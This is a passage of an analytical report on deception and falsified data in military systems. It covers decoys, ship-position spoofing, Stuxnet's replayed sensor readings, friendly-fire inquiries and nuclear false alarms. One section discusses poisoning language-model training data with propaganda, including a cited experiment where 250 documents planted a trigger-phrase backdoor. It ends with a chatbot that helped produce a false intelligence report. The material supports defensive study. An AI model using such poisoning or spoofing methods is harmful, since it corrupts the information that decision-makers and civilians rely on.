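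Even a highly automated attack can depend on deceiving people. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) describes a Ukrainian assault near Lyptsi in December 2024. Drones first dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to deceive soldiers with recordings of Ukrainian voices. Remotely operated and robotic vehicles then attacked from an unexpected direction and took a trench without any Ukrainian soldier crossing the front line. Nobody has established how much the recordings contributed, since the robots were also a surprise.

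### Who was fooled, and who is telling the story

These cases leave little doubt that decoys can provoke reactions and use up weapons, but they seldom show whether software or a person made the mistake. A missile launch could result from a classifier that mistook a decoy for an aircraft, a crew that misread a correct display, or a commander who ordered fire at everything. To find out which, an investigator would need to know how the software labelled the decoy, what the crew saw and who gave the order to fire.

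Armies rarely publish those details. The Jerusalem Post reports that the details of the Bekaa operation are still classified, and the CIA's 1984 study was released in 2021 with most of its paragraphs on air defence removed. Failed lures can also go unrecorded, because people have little reason to write about a decoy that everybody ignored.

Israel's deception also extended to published accounts of the battle. Ivry writes that the air force publicised the success of its E-2C radar aircraft as a cover story for other activity, and that some countries came to see the aircraft as the main reason for the victory. In fact, it had many difficulties over land. Clary's 1988 study, written from open sources, gives the E-2C a central role in controlling Israeli fighters. Some of that account may be accurate, but readers at the time could not have known which parts came from the cover story.

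In Ukraine, both the attacker and the defender have reasons to present the numbers selectively. Counting decoys as drones that failed to hit makes a defence look better. By the Institute's figures for December 2025, about 83% of all drones failed to hit, but only 72% of strike drones did. Emphasising decoys can also calm the public. After a very large attack in July 2025, Ihnat said "Let's ease the tension a little bit" before announcing that only about 300 of the drones were Shaheds, according to *There were about 300 "Shaheds" today, rest are decoy UAVs* (2025).

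Explanations for a defeat can be just as selective. The CIA found that the Syrians blamed their 1982 defeat on their Soviet weapons, not on how they had used them. That explanation protected Syrian officers, whereas the Soviet manufacturers would have benefited from blaming the crews. Without the missile batteries' records, an outsider cannot tell how much the weapons and their use each contributed to the defeat.

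## Recorded cases of falsified data

Falsified data can be easier to study than decoys, because ships broadcast their positions publicly and computer attacks leave code behind. False data can enter through a received signal, a shared database, an operator's display, or a language model's training text. A false signal is strictly a deceptive signal, but it becomes false data once a machine passes it on.

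### How a false satellite signal works

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a delay that long makes a satellite seem 300 metres farther away. Genuine signals travel about 20,000 kilometres and are very faint when they reach the ground. A spoofer sends stronger imitations with the timing that a receiver would observe somewhere else. Civilian GPS signals usually carry no proof of origin, so an ordinary receiver accepts the imitations.

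The imitation satellite signals all come from one antenna, so they take the same time to reach a given ship, and the ship's receiver treats this shared delay as an error in its own clock. Every receiver in range therefore calculates the same false position, wherever the ship really is. Large ships then broadcast that position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system meant to prevent collisions.

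*SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) looked for spoofing from a distance by searching for ships that were within about 10 kilometres of each other and suddenly reported positions within about 10 metres of each other. It found such jumps around Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Murmansk and the Black Sea between December 2025 and February 2026. Ships in the Israeli port of Haifa often appeared near an airport in Jordan. The method also flagged many ships around Amsterdam, where the researchers suspect faulty records.

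Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, searched for falsified ship positions worldwide, using reports from over 367,000 vessels between November 2024 and February 2025. They looked for impossible movements, such as speeds above 60 knots or jumps of more than 5 kilometres, and kept only places where many ships showed them together. They found 31 hotspots, at least 22 with strong evidence of spoofing. One was in the Red Sea, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 and was stuck for more than five weeks. Ships had reported the same false straight lines there in January, so a warning was possible months earlier.

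The number of ships counted as affected depends on the threshold. In the Gulf of Mexico hotspot, the strict test flagged 13 ships in the worst month, while the loose test flagged 1,196. The method also misses shifts in position of less than 5 kilometres. A careful opponent would use a shift that small to push a ship onto a reef without alarming its crew.

### The Baltic and the Gulf

Ship-tracking data show the position a receiver calculated, but not the signals that caused any error. To record those signals, researchers put a detector on a vessel off Gdańsk, about 55–60 kilometres from the coast of Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic. *GNSS Interference Monitoring in the Baltic Sea* (2025), by GPSPATRON and Gdynia Maritime University, reports the results.

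| Period in 2025 | Where the vessel was | Spoofing | Jamming only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June–31 July | Mostly at sea | 101 hours | 33 hours |
| August | In port, with two trips | 24 hours | 31 hours |
| September | In port, with one trip | 12 hours | 11 hours |
| 1–14 October | In port | Under 2 minutes | 9 hours |

The vessel spent more and more time in port, where the signals were much weaker, so the decline does not prove that spoofing became rarer. One signal was up to 15 decibels stronger in open water than in port, or about 30 times as powerful. The Earth's curvature, which limits a ground transmitter's range, may help explain the difference. Raymaker and colleagues' formula gives a maximum range of about 64 kilometres between a transmitter 100 metres up and a ship's antenna 30 metres above the water.

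All the major episodes combined forged GPS signals with jamming of the Russian, European and Chinese satellite navigation systems. Four kinds of transmitter switched on and off together, which suggests central coordination. GPSPATRON makes interference detectors and so gains from public concern, but its report says that navigation in the southern Baltic has not become unsafe.

Interference in the Persian Gulf affected far more ships at once. Windward, a maritime data company, counted about 970 a day in June 2025 (*Middle East on the Precipice*). Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* reported more than 1,100 in a single day soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026. Some ships appeared at airports, and one set of positions lay over a nuclear power plant. On 10 March, *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reported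 ships that falsely appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz.

When spoofing makes a ship appear to be at an airport, its crew soon notices the error and can find the ship's real position by radar and landmarks. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin who built an early civilian spoofer, explains in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* that the greater danger is losing track of other ships, because the crew's chart shows hundreds of them in false places. Traffic through the strait nearly stopped, partly because of spoofing, but also because missiles and drones had damaged at least five tankers and insurers were withdrawing cover.

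Humphreys is "quite certain" that Iran was spoofing ships in the strait. But UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* reports that both sides probably caused interference, and that Gulf states may have accepted disruption at home to divert Iran's Shahed drones. Israel accepted similar disruption in 2024 to divert missiles. The interference with ships may therefore be a side effect of attempts to mislead weapons.

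Many spoofed ships appear to travel in circles, which can be interpreted in different ways. Humphreys suspects that the circles are a default setting on cheap equipment. Winkel and colleagues say somebody may have designed some false tracks to look like ordinary manoeuvres.

In other cases, ships are clearly the intended targets. BIMCO's *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026), written for ships passing through Hormuz, warns that attackers have put fake ships on AIS near a vessel's course to provoke it into turning or changing speed. To counter this, BIMCO advises crews to trust radar and eyesight first.

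### Authentication and its limits at sea

The most direct defence against spoofing is a signal whose origin the receiver can verify. Military GPS signals are encrypted, and Europe's Galileo satellites now attach a digital signature to a civilian navigation message. The signature proves who composed the message but not when or where it was first received, so an opponent can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay. An opponent can also jam the signed signals. Off Gdańsk, the transmitters jammed Galileo while forging GPS, so a ship would have been left with signals it couldn't verify.

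Old equipment is another obstacle. Humphreys estimates that ships' receivers are about 15 years out of date, and some use only GPS on a single frequency. An iPad might do better, but insurers could refuse to pay after a collision if the crew used unapproved equipment.

Crews can also check their position against signals other than those from navigation satellites. In a Pentagon exercise in the Mojave Desert, Zak Kassas's laboratory at Ohio State University used signals from mobile-phone masts to guide a ground vehicle for nearly five kilometres during GPS jamming, with an error of a couple of metres. Ships far from shore are out of range of such masts, but Kassas also uses signals from Starlink and weather satellites.

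### Warships that never left port

Someone can also invent a ship's track without deceiving the ship. On 18 June 2021, the public website MarineTraffic showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen* within two nautical miles of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol in Crimea. Webcams showed both in the Ukrainian port of Odesa, about 180 miles away. Eleven days later, tracking sites showed the American destroyer USS *Ross* five miles off Crimea with a Ukrainian patrol boat. The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites* reports that the US Navy confirmed the destroyer was also in Odesa.

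Bjorn Bergman, a researcher who normally monitors fishing vessels, found many more false tracks. According to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory (2021), those since August 2020 involved over 100 warships from at least 14 European countries, Russia and the United States. Some of the tracks entered disputed waters or approached foreign naval bases.

The research team identified a pattern in the false messages, then compared them with positions it could verify. Engadget reports that the false messages had all come through receivers on shore, while satellites had picked up the ships' real positions. This suggests that somebody fed the false messages into the shore network or broadcast them near a receiver. If the ships themselves had transmitted the false positions, satellites should have picked those up too.

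Nobody has established who falsified the ship locations. Humphreys told the Texas laboratory's readers that the data fitted a Russian pattern of disinformation, but soon afterwards sounded less sure. In Iowa Public Radio's *More Than 100 Falsified Ship Locations Cause Confusion At Sea* (2021), Humphreys says that the false Russian warships cast doubt on this idea, although Russia could have included its own ships to avert suspicion. A third party may also have been responsible.

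The motive is just as uncertain. Five days after the faked visit, *Defender* did sail near Crimea, and Russia said that its forces had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. RUSI's *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender* suggests that the false track could have been mischief or an attempt to build up evidence of hostile intent, but calls this surmise. The false track may not have affected Russia's response, since *Defender* was actually there this time. Most warships turn AIS off on active duty, so a navy would have reason to doubt such a track, though journalists and the public might be easier to fool.

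Humphreys has proposed adding a digital signature to each AIS message. This would make it much harder to invent a warship, but would require replacing hundreds of thousands of radios. Signatures wouldn't help in the Gulf, where genuine ships would sign the false positions their own receivers had calculated. They also wouldn't stop a captain from lying about a ship's position. Scientific American's *How Dark-Fleet Ships Use A Digital Trick to Disappear* describes a previously sanctioned tanker that reportedly broadcast false coordinates before US forces seized it off Venezuela.

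Aircraft can also transmit false identities. A Reuters analysis carried by The Jerusalem Post describes at least 23 flights by a large Chinese military drone over the South China Sea since August 2025. The drone transmitted the registration numbers of other aircraft, including a Belarusian cargo plane and a British Typhoon fighter. Analysts think China may be testing decoy methods for an invasion of Taiwan. The false registrations fooled few close observers because the drone kept using a call sign they already knew, but software that checked only the registration number could have identified it as a Typhoon.

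### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm found in 2010, is the best-documented case of false data defeating both an automated system and the people watching it. It had attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where small industrial computers called controllers ran thousands of centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed. The worm altered the controllers' programs.

Ralph Langner, a German control-systems specialist who analysed the code, found two attacks. The first closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. Before closing them, the code recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, which it then replayed in a loop. The plant's automatic protection system should have released the pressure, but it received only the recording and did nothing. Operators saw normal readings too. The second attack made the centrifuges spin too fast and, on other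 occasions, slowed them almost to a stop, while the screens still showed the usual speed.

Iran replaced about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, and its president later admitted that malicious software had damaged a limited number of them. The worm's exact share of the damage is uncertain because this model of centrifuge often broke down anyway. The method of deception is much more certain because researchers could read it in the code without relying on either government's account.

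The Stuxnet attack did not depend on haste. Engineers had months to find out why centrifuges were failing, but the extra time helped them little while they kept consulting falsified readings. Stuxnet therefore supports the claim about trust in technical outputs better than the claim about machine speed. It is a less direct guide to combat because Natanz was an industrial plant with a fixed layout, which the attackers evidently knew in great detail. They would have far less time to learn how a mobile air-defence battery worked.

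A pressure gauge or speed sensor with its own wiring and display could have exposed the deception, because it would have shown different readings from the screens. Langner pointed out that staff in the centrifuge hall might even have heard the machines slow down if they had taken off their ear protection. An independent check works only if the attacker can't reach it too and somebody looks at it, and it is hard to keep people looking when the main display has been right for years.

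### What happened to Syria's radars in 2007

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a suspected nuclear reactor in eastern Syria, and Syrian air defences failed to stop them. According to some accounts, Israel had entered the air-defence network and made its screens show an empty sky. If so, the raid would be a nearly complete example of exploiting an enemy's system with false data in war.

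The evidence comes mainly from unnamed sources. *Aviation Week* reported that autumn that American industry and military officials believed Israel had used something like Suter, a US system that could enter an enemy's air-defence network, see what its radars detected and manipulate the sensors. Suter's existence makes the story technically plausible, and the aircraft's safe return is consistent with it. But the magazine also reported that Israel had attacked a Syrian radar site near the Turkish border with jamming and bombs, and that attack could have opened a gap in Syria's air defences without any false data.

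The claim remains possible but unproven. Israel acknowledged the raid in 2018 but did not explain how its aircraft got through, and Syria has published no radar recordings. Both have reasons not to dispute the story. Israel benefits if its enemies distrust their own equipment, and for Syrian commanders a computer attack is a less embarrassing explanation than poor radar coverage.

### Propaganda in training data

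Falsehoods can also get into a system years before anyone uses it. Many developers train language models on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each monthly release has about two billion items. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, searched the archive for material from known propaganda operations. In November 2024, the archive contained 37 English-language articles from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. A year later, it contained roughly 40,000.

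To find out whether such material ends up in a model, the researchers gave the first sentence of an article to Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model made by Meta, and let it continue. If it reproduced the rest, the article was probably in its training data. They couldn't test most Pravda articles this way because the model's training data ended in December 2023, so they tried older material.

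| Source | Presence in Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| An article by the Russian state outlet RT on "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms | Empty pages, because the archive's crawler does not run JavaScript | Not reproduced |
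| A press release linked to Glassbridge, about a Chinese state documentary | Readable text | Reproduced almost word for word |

What the model absorbed depended on a developer's filters and the way a website is built, as well as on quantity. The Chinese operation seems to have hidden its articles from the crawler by accident.

The audit shows that propaganda can pass from the web into a model, but not that it changes the model's advice. A model can reproduce an RT article and still describe it as false. DFRLab writes that the volume of Pravda material will "almost certainly" skew future answers. It cites an experiment by Anthropic and British researchers in which 250 malicious documents trained models of various sizes to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. That is a much narrower effect than changing their answers about a war. In the game experiment described earlier, models trained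 on false facts seldom acted on them.

There is stronger evidence that chatbots repeat propaganda they find while searching the web. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) found in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda 33% of the time. A developer can deal with this fairly easily by blocking the sites, but text already in a trained model is harder to remove.

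INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, argues that data poisoning is attractive because the attacker does not have to break into anything. Developers who reuse public data and models, as makers of military image detectors often do, may themselves bring the false material past the defences.

Militaries could instead train models on their own verified records. Jennifer Swanson, a US Army official, proposed this in Breaking Defense (2024), saying that every commercial language model trained on the internet was already "poisoned". Verified records exclude most propaganda, but they also leave out much of the text that makes a language model useful, and secret intelligence reports can still be wrong.

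Another defence is provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and who has changed it. Breaking Defense's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, an opinion article, calls for such records for every model used in defence or intelligence. Provenance makes it possible to remove a source once it is found to be bad. It can't show whether an article is true, and the RT article's origin was never a secret. For stored data, Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) finds that ordinary measures such as access controls, monitoring and encryption would reduce many of the risks. These measures stop an intruder from editing a file but don't protect against false data from a trusted supplier.

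### Mixing secret and open data

In a November 2026 article, Georgetown University researchers Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco note that decision support systems generally work better with more data, so militaries have a reason to combine their own sensors and intelligence with commercial and public sources. Each added source also gives an opponent another place to plant false data. Bresnick and Probasco expect opponents to attack this data as the systems become more valuable, and AI makes forged documents and synthetic images cheaper to produce.

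They also warn that an attack meant only to fool a targeting system could harm civilians, who use many of the same sources. In an earlier article with Cole McFaul, summarised in The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, they give the examples of flooding social media with false signals and disrupting commercial satellite-imagery companies. Either could provoke an unintended escalation.

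Recorded cases of navigation spoofing support the warning about civilians. Israel's spoofing against missiles in 2024 disrupted delivery services and dating apps, and false signals caused a 75,000-ton container ship to run aground in the Red Sea. There is less evidence of corrupted data misleading a military's AI. The article's main example, in which US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship, involved no known deception.

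Combining sources can also help the defender. Researchers exposed the false warships by comparing one open source with others, and a navy that used only its own data might have taken longer to learn what the public was seeing. But the sources have to be independent, and ship-tracking websites are not independent of each other when they all receive data from the same shore station near Odesa.

### Whether any military decision changed

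No public account shows that a commander gave a different order because someone had falsified the data in a decision support system. The ship tracks drew attention online but led to no known military response, and it remains unclear whether poisoned training text has affected any Pentagon system.

The closest recorded cases are two drone shootdowns in the Baltic states. On 19 May 2026, a drone flew from Russia into Estonia around noon, and a Romanian F-16 on NATO duty shot it down at 12:14. Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026) reports that Estonia identified the drone as belonging to Ukraine, which NATO supports, and that Estonia's military said Russia had been jamming and spoofing GPS in the area. In August, an Italian Eurofighter shot down another drone over Latvia. LBC's *Nato jets scrambled as alliance forced to shoot down 'Russian suicide drone'*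 describes it as probably Ukrainian too, and Latvia's military blamed Russian electromagnetic warfare.

Ukraine says that Russia deliberately redirects its drones into the Baltic states. Russia had something to gain. Latvia's government had fallen the week before the Estonian incident over its handling of stray drones, and on the day of the incident Russia's foreign intelligence service threatened Latvia with retaliation for supposedly hosting Ukrainian drone crews. But Russia could have caused the same incidents unintentionally while protecting its own ports and refineries. It's also unclear how much spoofing contributed, since a drone can wander off course when jamming leaves it with no position.

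If spoofing did divert the drone, it misled the drone's navigation system, not the people who decided to fire. They had been tracking the drone before it crossed the border, and Estonia's defence minister said they acted because of its trajectory, according to WOKV's *Romanian jet shoots down what’s believed to have been a Ukrainian drone*. They would have had the same reason to shoot if a broken part had sent it there, so better checks on NATO's data would not have prevented the shootdown. Ukraine could have reduced the risk by fitting its drones with navigation that is harder to spoof, or by planning routes farther from the border, as Estonia had asked.

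## Investigations of accidents and false alarms

In an accident, a fault or coincidence produces the kind of false input that an opponent might create deliberately, and investigators can often trace how that input led a military to use force.

Investigated incidents are a skewed sample because inquiries follow deaths and famous scares, while false tracks that crews quickly dismiss go unreported. The inquiries are therefore more useful for understanding how false inputs lead to the use of force than for estimating how often they do.

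### The British Tornado, March 2003

An American Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, and killed both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. Their rules allowed them to shoot down an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, so they fired.

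The software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, to cover the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. That threat was very unlikely to be present, because anti-radiation missiles normally come from aircraft and Iraq's air force did not fly during the invasion, though the crew could not have been sure of that at the time.

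A working IFF reply would have saved the Tornado. Its equipment had passed a check before engine start, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, so the crew did not know to follow the procedures for flying without IFF. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry listed the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure might have disabled both modes.

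The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on the way from the United States. It could therefore reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and it had no wider picture of the airspace.

According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the gap matters because, in the earlier model of checking times, having ten seconds instead of a minute cuts the chance of finishing a check from 63% to 15%.

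According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the failure of the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within existing rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but considered the rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft. Five of the eight contributory factors it identified concerned how the US Army had programmed, equipped or used Patriot.

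### The American F-18, April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put Patriot launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a second look at each target. Hawley explains that the batteries could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status.

This safeguard failed on 2 April, when the false missile track described earlier appeared. The battalion officer ordered the launchers readied, meaning only to prepare, but the order removed the last barrier to firing. As the interceptor approached the supposed missile, it switched on its own seeker, which found no missile but detected a US Navy F-18 returning to its carrier. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

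In Hawley's later account, interference created the track and the F-18 was simply in the wrong place. Official accounts differ. The investigation's summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, states that two batteries reported an incoming missile and that the command centre "had to quickly launch" an interceptor, which makes the launch sound intentional. A press report archived by the AI Incident Database and Hawley's own 2007 study both describe a battery mistaking the aircraft for a missile.

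If the radar misread a real aircraft, an opponent trying to repeat the error would have to change how that aircraft looked to the radar. If interference created a track where there was no aircraft, an opponent with a suitable transmitter might be able to do the same. A false track could kill a friendly pilot only if an aircraft were where the interceptor's seeker was searching, so an opponent could more dependably use one to make the defender waste an interceptor.

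The two batteries' reports may also have seemed to confirm each other. But the batteries used the same kind of radar and software, and the same interference could have affected both.

### Trusting the system without question

The British inquiry found that the US Army's training, which taught operators to react quickly and trust the system, was one of the contributory factors. The training concentrated on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, also found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. According to Hawley, Patriot's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question", and the Army's own inquiry criticised training that favoured "rote drills" over judgement.

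This culture had grown since the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that this information did not reach crews' training or procedures. After the war, the Army reduced the training and experience of its crews. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years focusing mainly on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

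The crews had some reason to trust Patriot. In 2003 it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one. The problem was the large number of coalition flights in the same airspace, about 41,000.

Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft, or about one error per 20,500 coalition flights. The two rates differ so much because almost everything in the sky was friendly, which is the base-rate effect again. The Board concluded that a design suited to a heavy missile attack was a poor match for this war.

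These findings on culture are only partly independent, because the British and American investigators shared information and Hawley drew on the Army's inquiries. Hawley had also warned about the dangers of the automatic mode in 1992, which makes the account more credible but also gives Hawley a stake in it. None of the three sources compared crews that trusted the system with crews that were sceptical of it.

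The crew that fired on the Tornado checked the software's output by sending an IFF query before firing. Their mistake was to treat the lack of a reply as strong evidence that the aircraft was hostile. The Board found that the encrypted IFF system had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. A crew who knew this might have waited, which would probably have prevented the attack.

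### What the Army and the RAF changed

After the F-18 incident, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Getting permission often takes longer than the time available to stop a ballistic missile, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. An opponent who could cause such an accident might therefore gain more from the defender's reaction than from the loss of the aircraft.

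To address the silent failure, the RAF recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit display a warning for any type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence was implementing these recommendations by May 2004. The Defense Science Board asked for safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control over Patriot.

The Army added oversight of firing decisions and used scenarios similar to the 2003 accidents to train crews to question the software's classifications. It also tested a larger command post, the Fire Coordination Center, because it no longer considered two people in a van enough to run an engagement.

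Hawley reports that in the 2006 test, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that cause them, were still "all-too-frequent". The trial unit had completed its training events without reaching the required standard, so poor preparation may explain the results better than the new command post does. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. Crews had become more willing to believe that Patriot could be wrong, but the Army had not substantially lengthened their training.

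### When people misread good data

The new command post resembled the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, where a larger team can still make a fatal mistake, as happened aboard the USS *Vincennes* on 3 July 1988. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

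The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, examined the ship's recorded data, which showed the airliner climbing and giving a civilian IFF reply. But a crew member had reported a military reply, possibly from another aircraft at the airport, and others came to believe the track was an Iranian F-14 fighter. Some then reported that it was descending and speeding up. The inquiry blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", an unconscious tendency to make information fit an expected story.

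The captain had nearly four minutes after learning of the possible threat, more than the Tornado's attackers had by either account. The extra time did not help because the people advising the captain kept repeating incorrect information about the aircraft. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, had judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

The ship's displays contributed to the error. Aegis tracked the aircraft's altitude correctly, but the large displays did not show it, so the crew had to compare successive numbers on a smaller screen to see whether the aircraft was climbing.

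The crew had received warnings of possible Iranian attacks and knew that F-14s were operating from Bandar Abbas. An opponent could use false intelligence to make a crew expect an attack, which could lead them to misread accurate screens in the same way.

Removing automation does not remove the risk of mistaken attacks. In 2026 the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait, reportedly to a Kuwaiti fighter with a pilot on board. If that is right, a piloted aircraft shot down more friendly aircraft than Patriot did in 2003. How far this counts against human judgement depends on what the pilot saw, because a ground controller with a false track could have directed the attack. In 2003, according to the Defense Science Board's review, an American pilot also fired on a Patriot battery in the belief that it was an enemy missile system.

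### NORAD's false attacks, 1979 and 1980

Errors in nuclear warning systems have been more frightening but less harmful. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed a massive Soviet strike because data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system. Interceptor aircraft took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and concluded within about six minutes that no attack was under way.

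This accident closely resembled expert data manipulation. Somebody had designed the false data to look like a real attack, so officers could not simply dismiss it. The deception failed because the false data entered the system after the sensors, whose own readings were still correct and easy to obtain.

On 3 June 1980 a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused another alarm. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to test the lines, and these normally reported zero missiles. The chip turned some zeros into twos, so screens elsewhere showed attacks of various sizes. American bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers followed no sensible pattern, the command posts' screens disagreed, and the sensors again showed nothing. The fault returned three days later, while engineers were trying to find it.

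Inconsistent screens exposed the faulty chip, but an intruder who altered the messages could have made the screens agree. Checking the sensors would still have exposed the false warning. NORAD afterwards moved its testing off the live system and improved the error checks on its messages, but these checks protect better against accidents than against someone who understands them.

### Petrov's five missiles

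On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the flames of missile engines.

Petrov later said he judged the alarm false because the system was new and seemed unreliable, ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. In terms of the threshold formula, an alarm showing five missiles was more likely to come from a fault than from an attack. Radar could not confirm or rule out an attack at first, because missiles launched from America would travel for several minutes before radar could detect them.

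Petrov stopped a false alarm from going up the chain of command as a real one, but the evidence does not establish that he alone prevented a nuclear war. His job was to report an attack, not to order a launch, and others further up the chain might also have doubted the alarm or waited for radar confirmation. The account also relies heavily on his own memories.

Petrov's reasoning would be less useful against deception. An opponent who knew that Soviet officers expected a huge first strike could fake a huge one. A real attacker could exploit that expectation by starting with only a few missiles.

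### RYAN and the search for warning signs

RYAN, a Soviet intelligence programme to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, began in 1981 and developed problems over years. Its name came from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad watched for signs such as lights burning late in government offices or unusual activity at blood banks.

A related KGB computer model compared Soviet power with American power, which it fixed at 100. According to a 1990 report to the US president's intelligence advisory board, the model used about 40,000 weighted items. Soviet analysts considered a score of 60 adequate, but by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. The score looked precise, even though people had chosen the items and their weights.

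Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that colleagues reported alarming signs they did not believe because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow could then treat the reports as confirmation of its fears. An opponent could easily have added false signs, but the KGB's warning programme could also produce them without outside interference.

RYAN is good evidence that a slow system can be wrong for years if it rewards people for agreeing. It is weaker evidence that a computer can drive a country towards war, because historians disagree about how far Soviet leaders believed its output. No single check explains why those leaders did not attack, but their own caution and contradictory reports from other sources may both have contributed.

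### Time, a second sensor or a doubting person

| Case | Source of the error | What checked it |
|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Crew misread accurate data | Nothing, though a nearby captain judged correctly |
| Tornado, 2003 | Broad criteria and a silent transponder | Nothing |
| F-18, 2003 | False missile track and a misunderstood order | Nothing, because the standby rule failed |
| NORAD, 1979 | Simulated attack in the live system | Satellites and radars |
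| NORAD, 1980 | Faulty chip | Conflicting screens, then satellites and radars |
| Petrov, 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | A doubting person, then the absence of radar confirmation |
| RYAN, from 1981 | Biased reporting and arbitrary weights | No single check |

Time helped when it allowed new evidence to arrive. The NORAD officers used their few minutes to consult sensors, whereas RYAN's staff had years but kept collecting the same kind of evidence. The Tornado shootdown is a partial exception, because a short delay would have let the software correct itself without the Patriot crew consulting anybody.

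Doubt was more useful when people could check a second source. Petrov had to rely on his judgement about American strategy until radar could confirm or rule out an attack. On the *Vincennes*, a screen showed the aircraft's correct altitude, and the crew of a nearby frigate had assessed the aircraft correctly, but neither changed the decision. An opponent would therefore want to choose a moment when the second source was missing or when the crew already expected an attack.

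Nuclear officers also had a strong reason to check, since a mistaken launch could destroy their own country. A Patriot crew who thought a missile was heading for their radar risked being killed if they waited. These incentives may explain the difference in outcomes as much as better procedures do.

### The Chinese ship and the chatbot

The near-boarding of a Chinese ship, mentioned earlier, took place in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that a chatbot had helped produce the false report about the ship's cargo.

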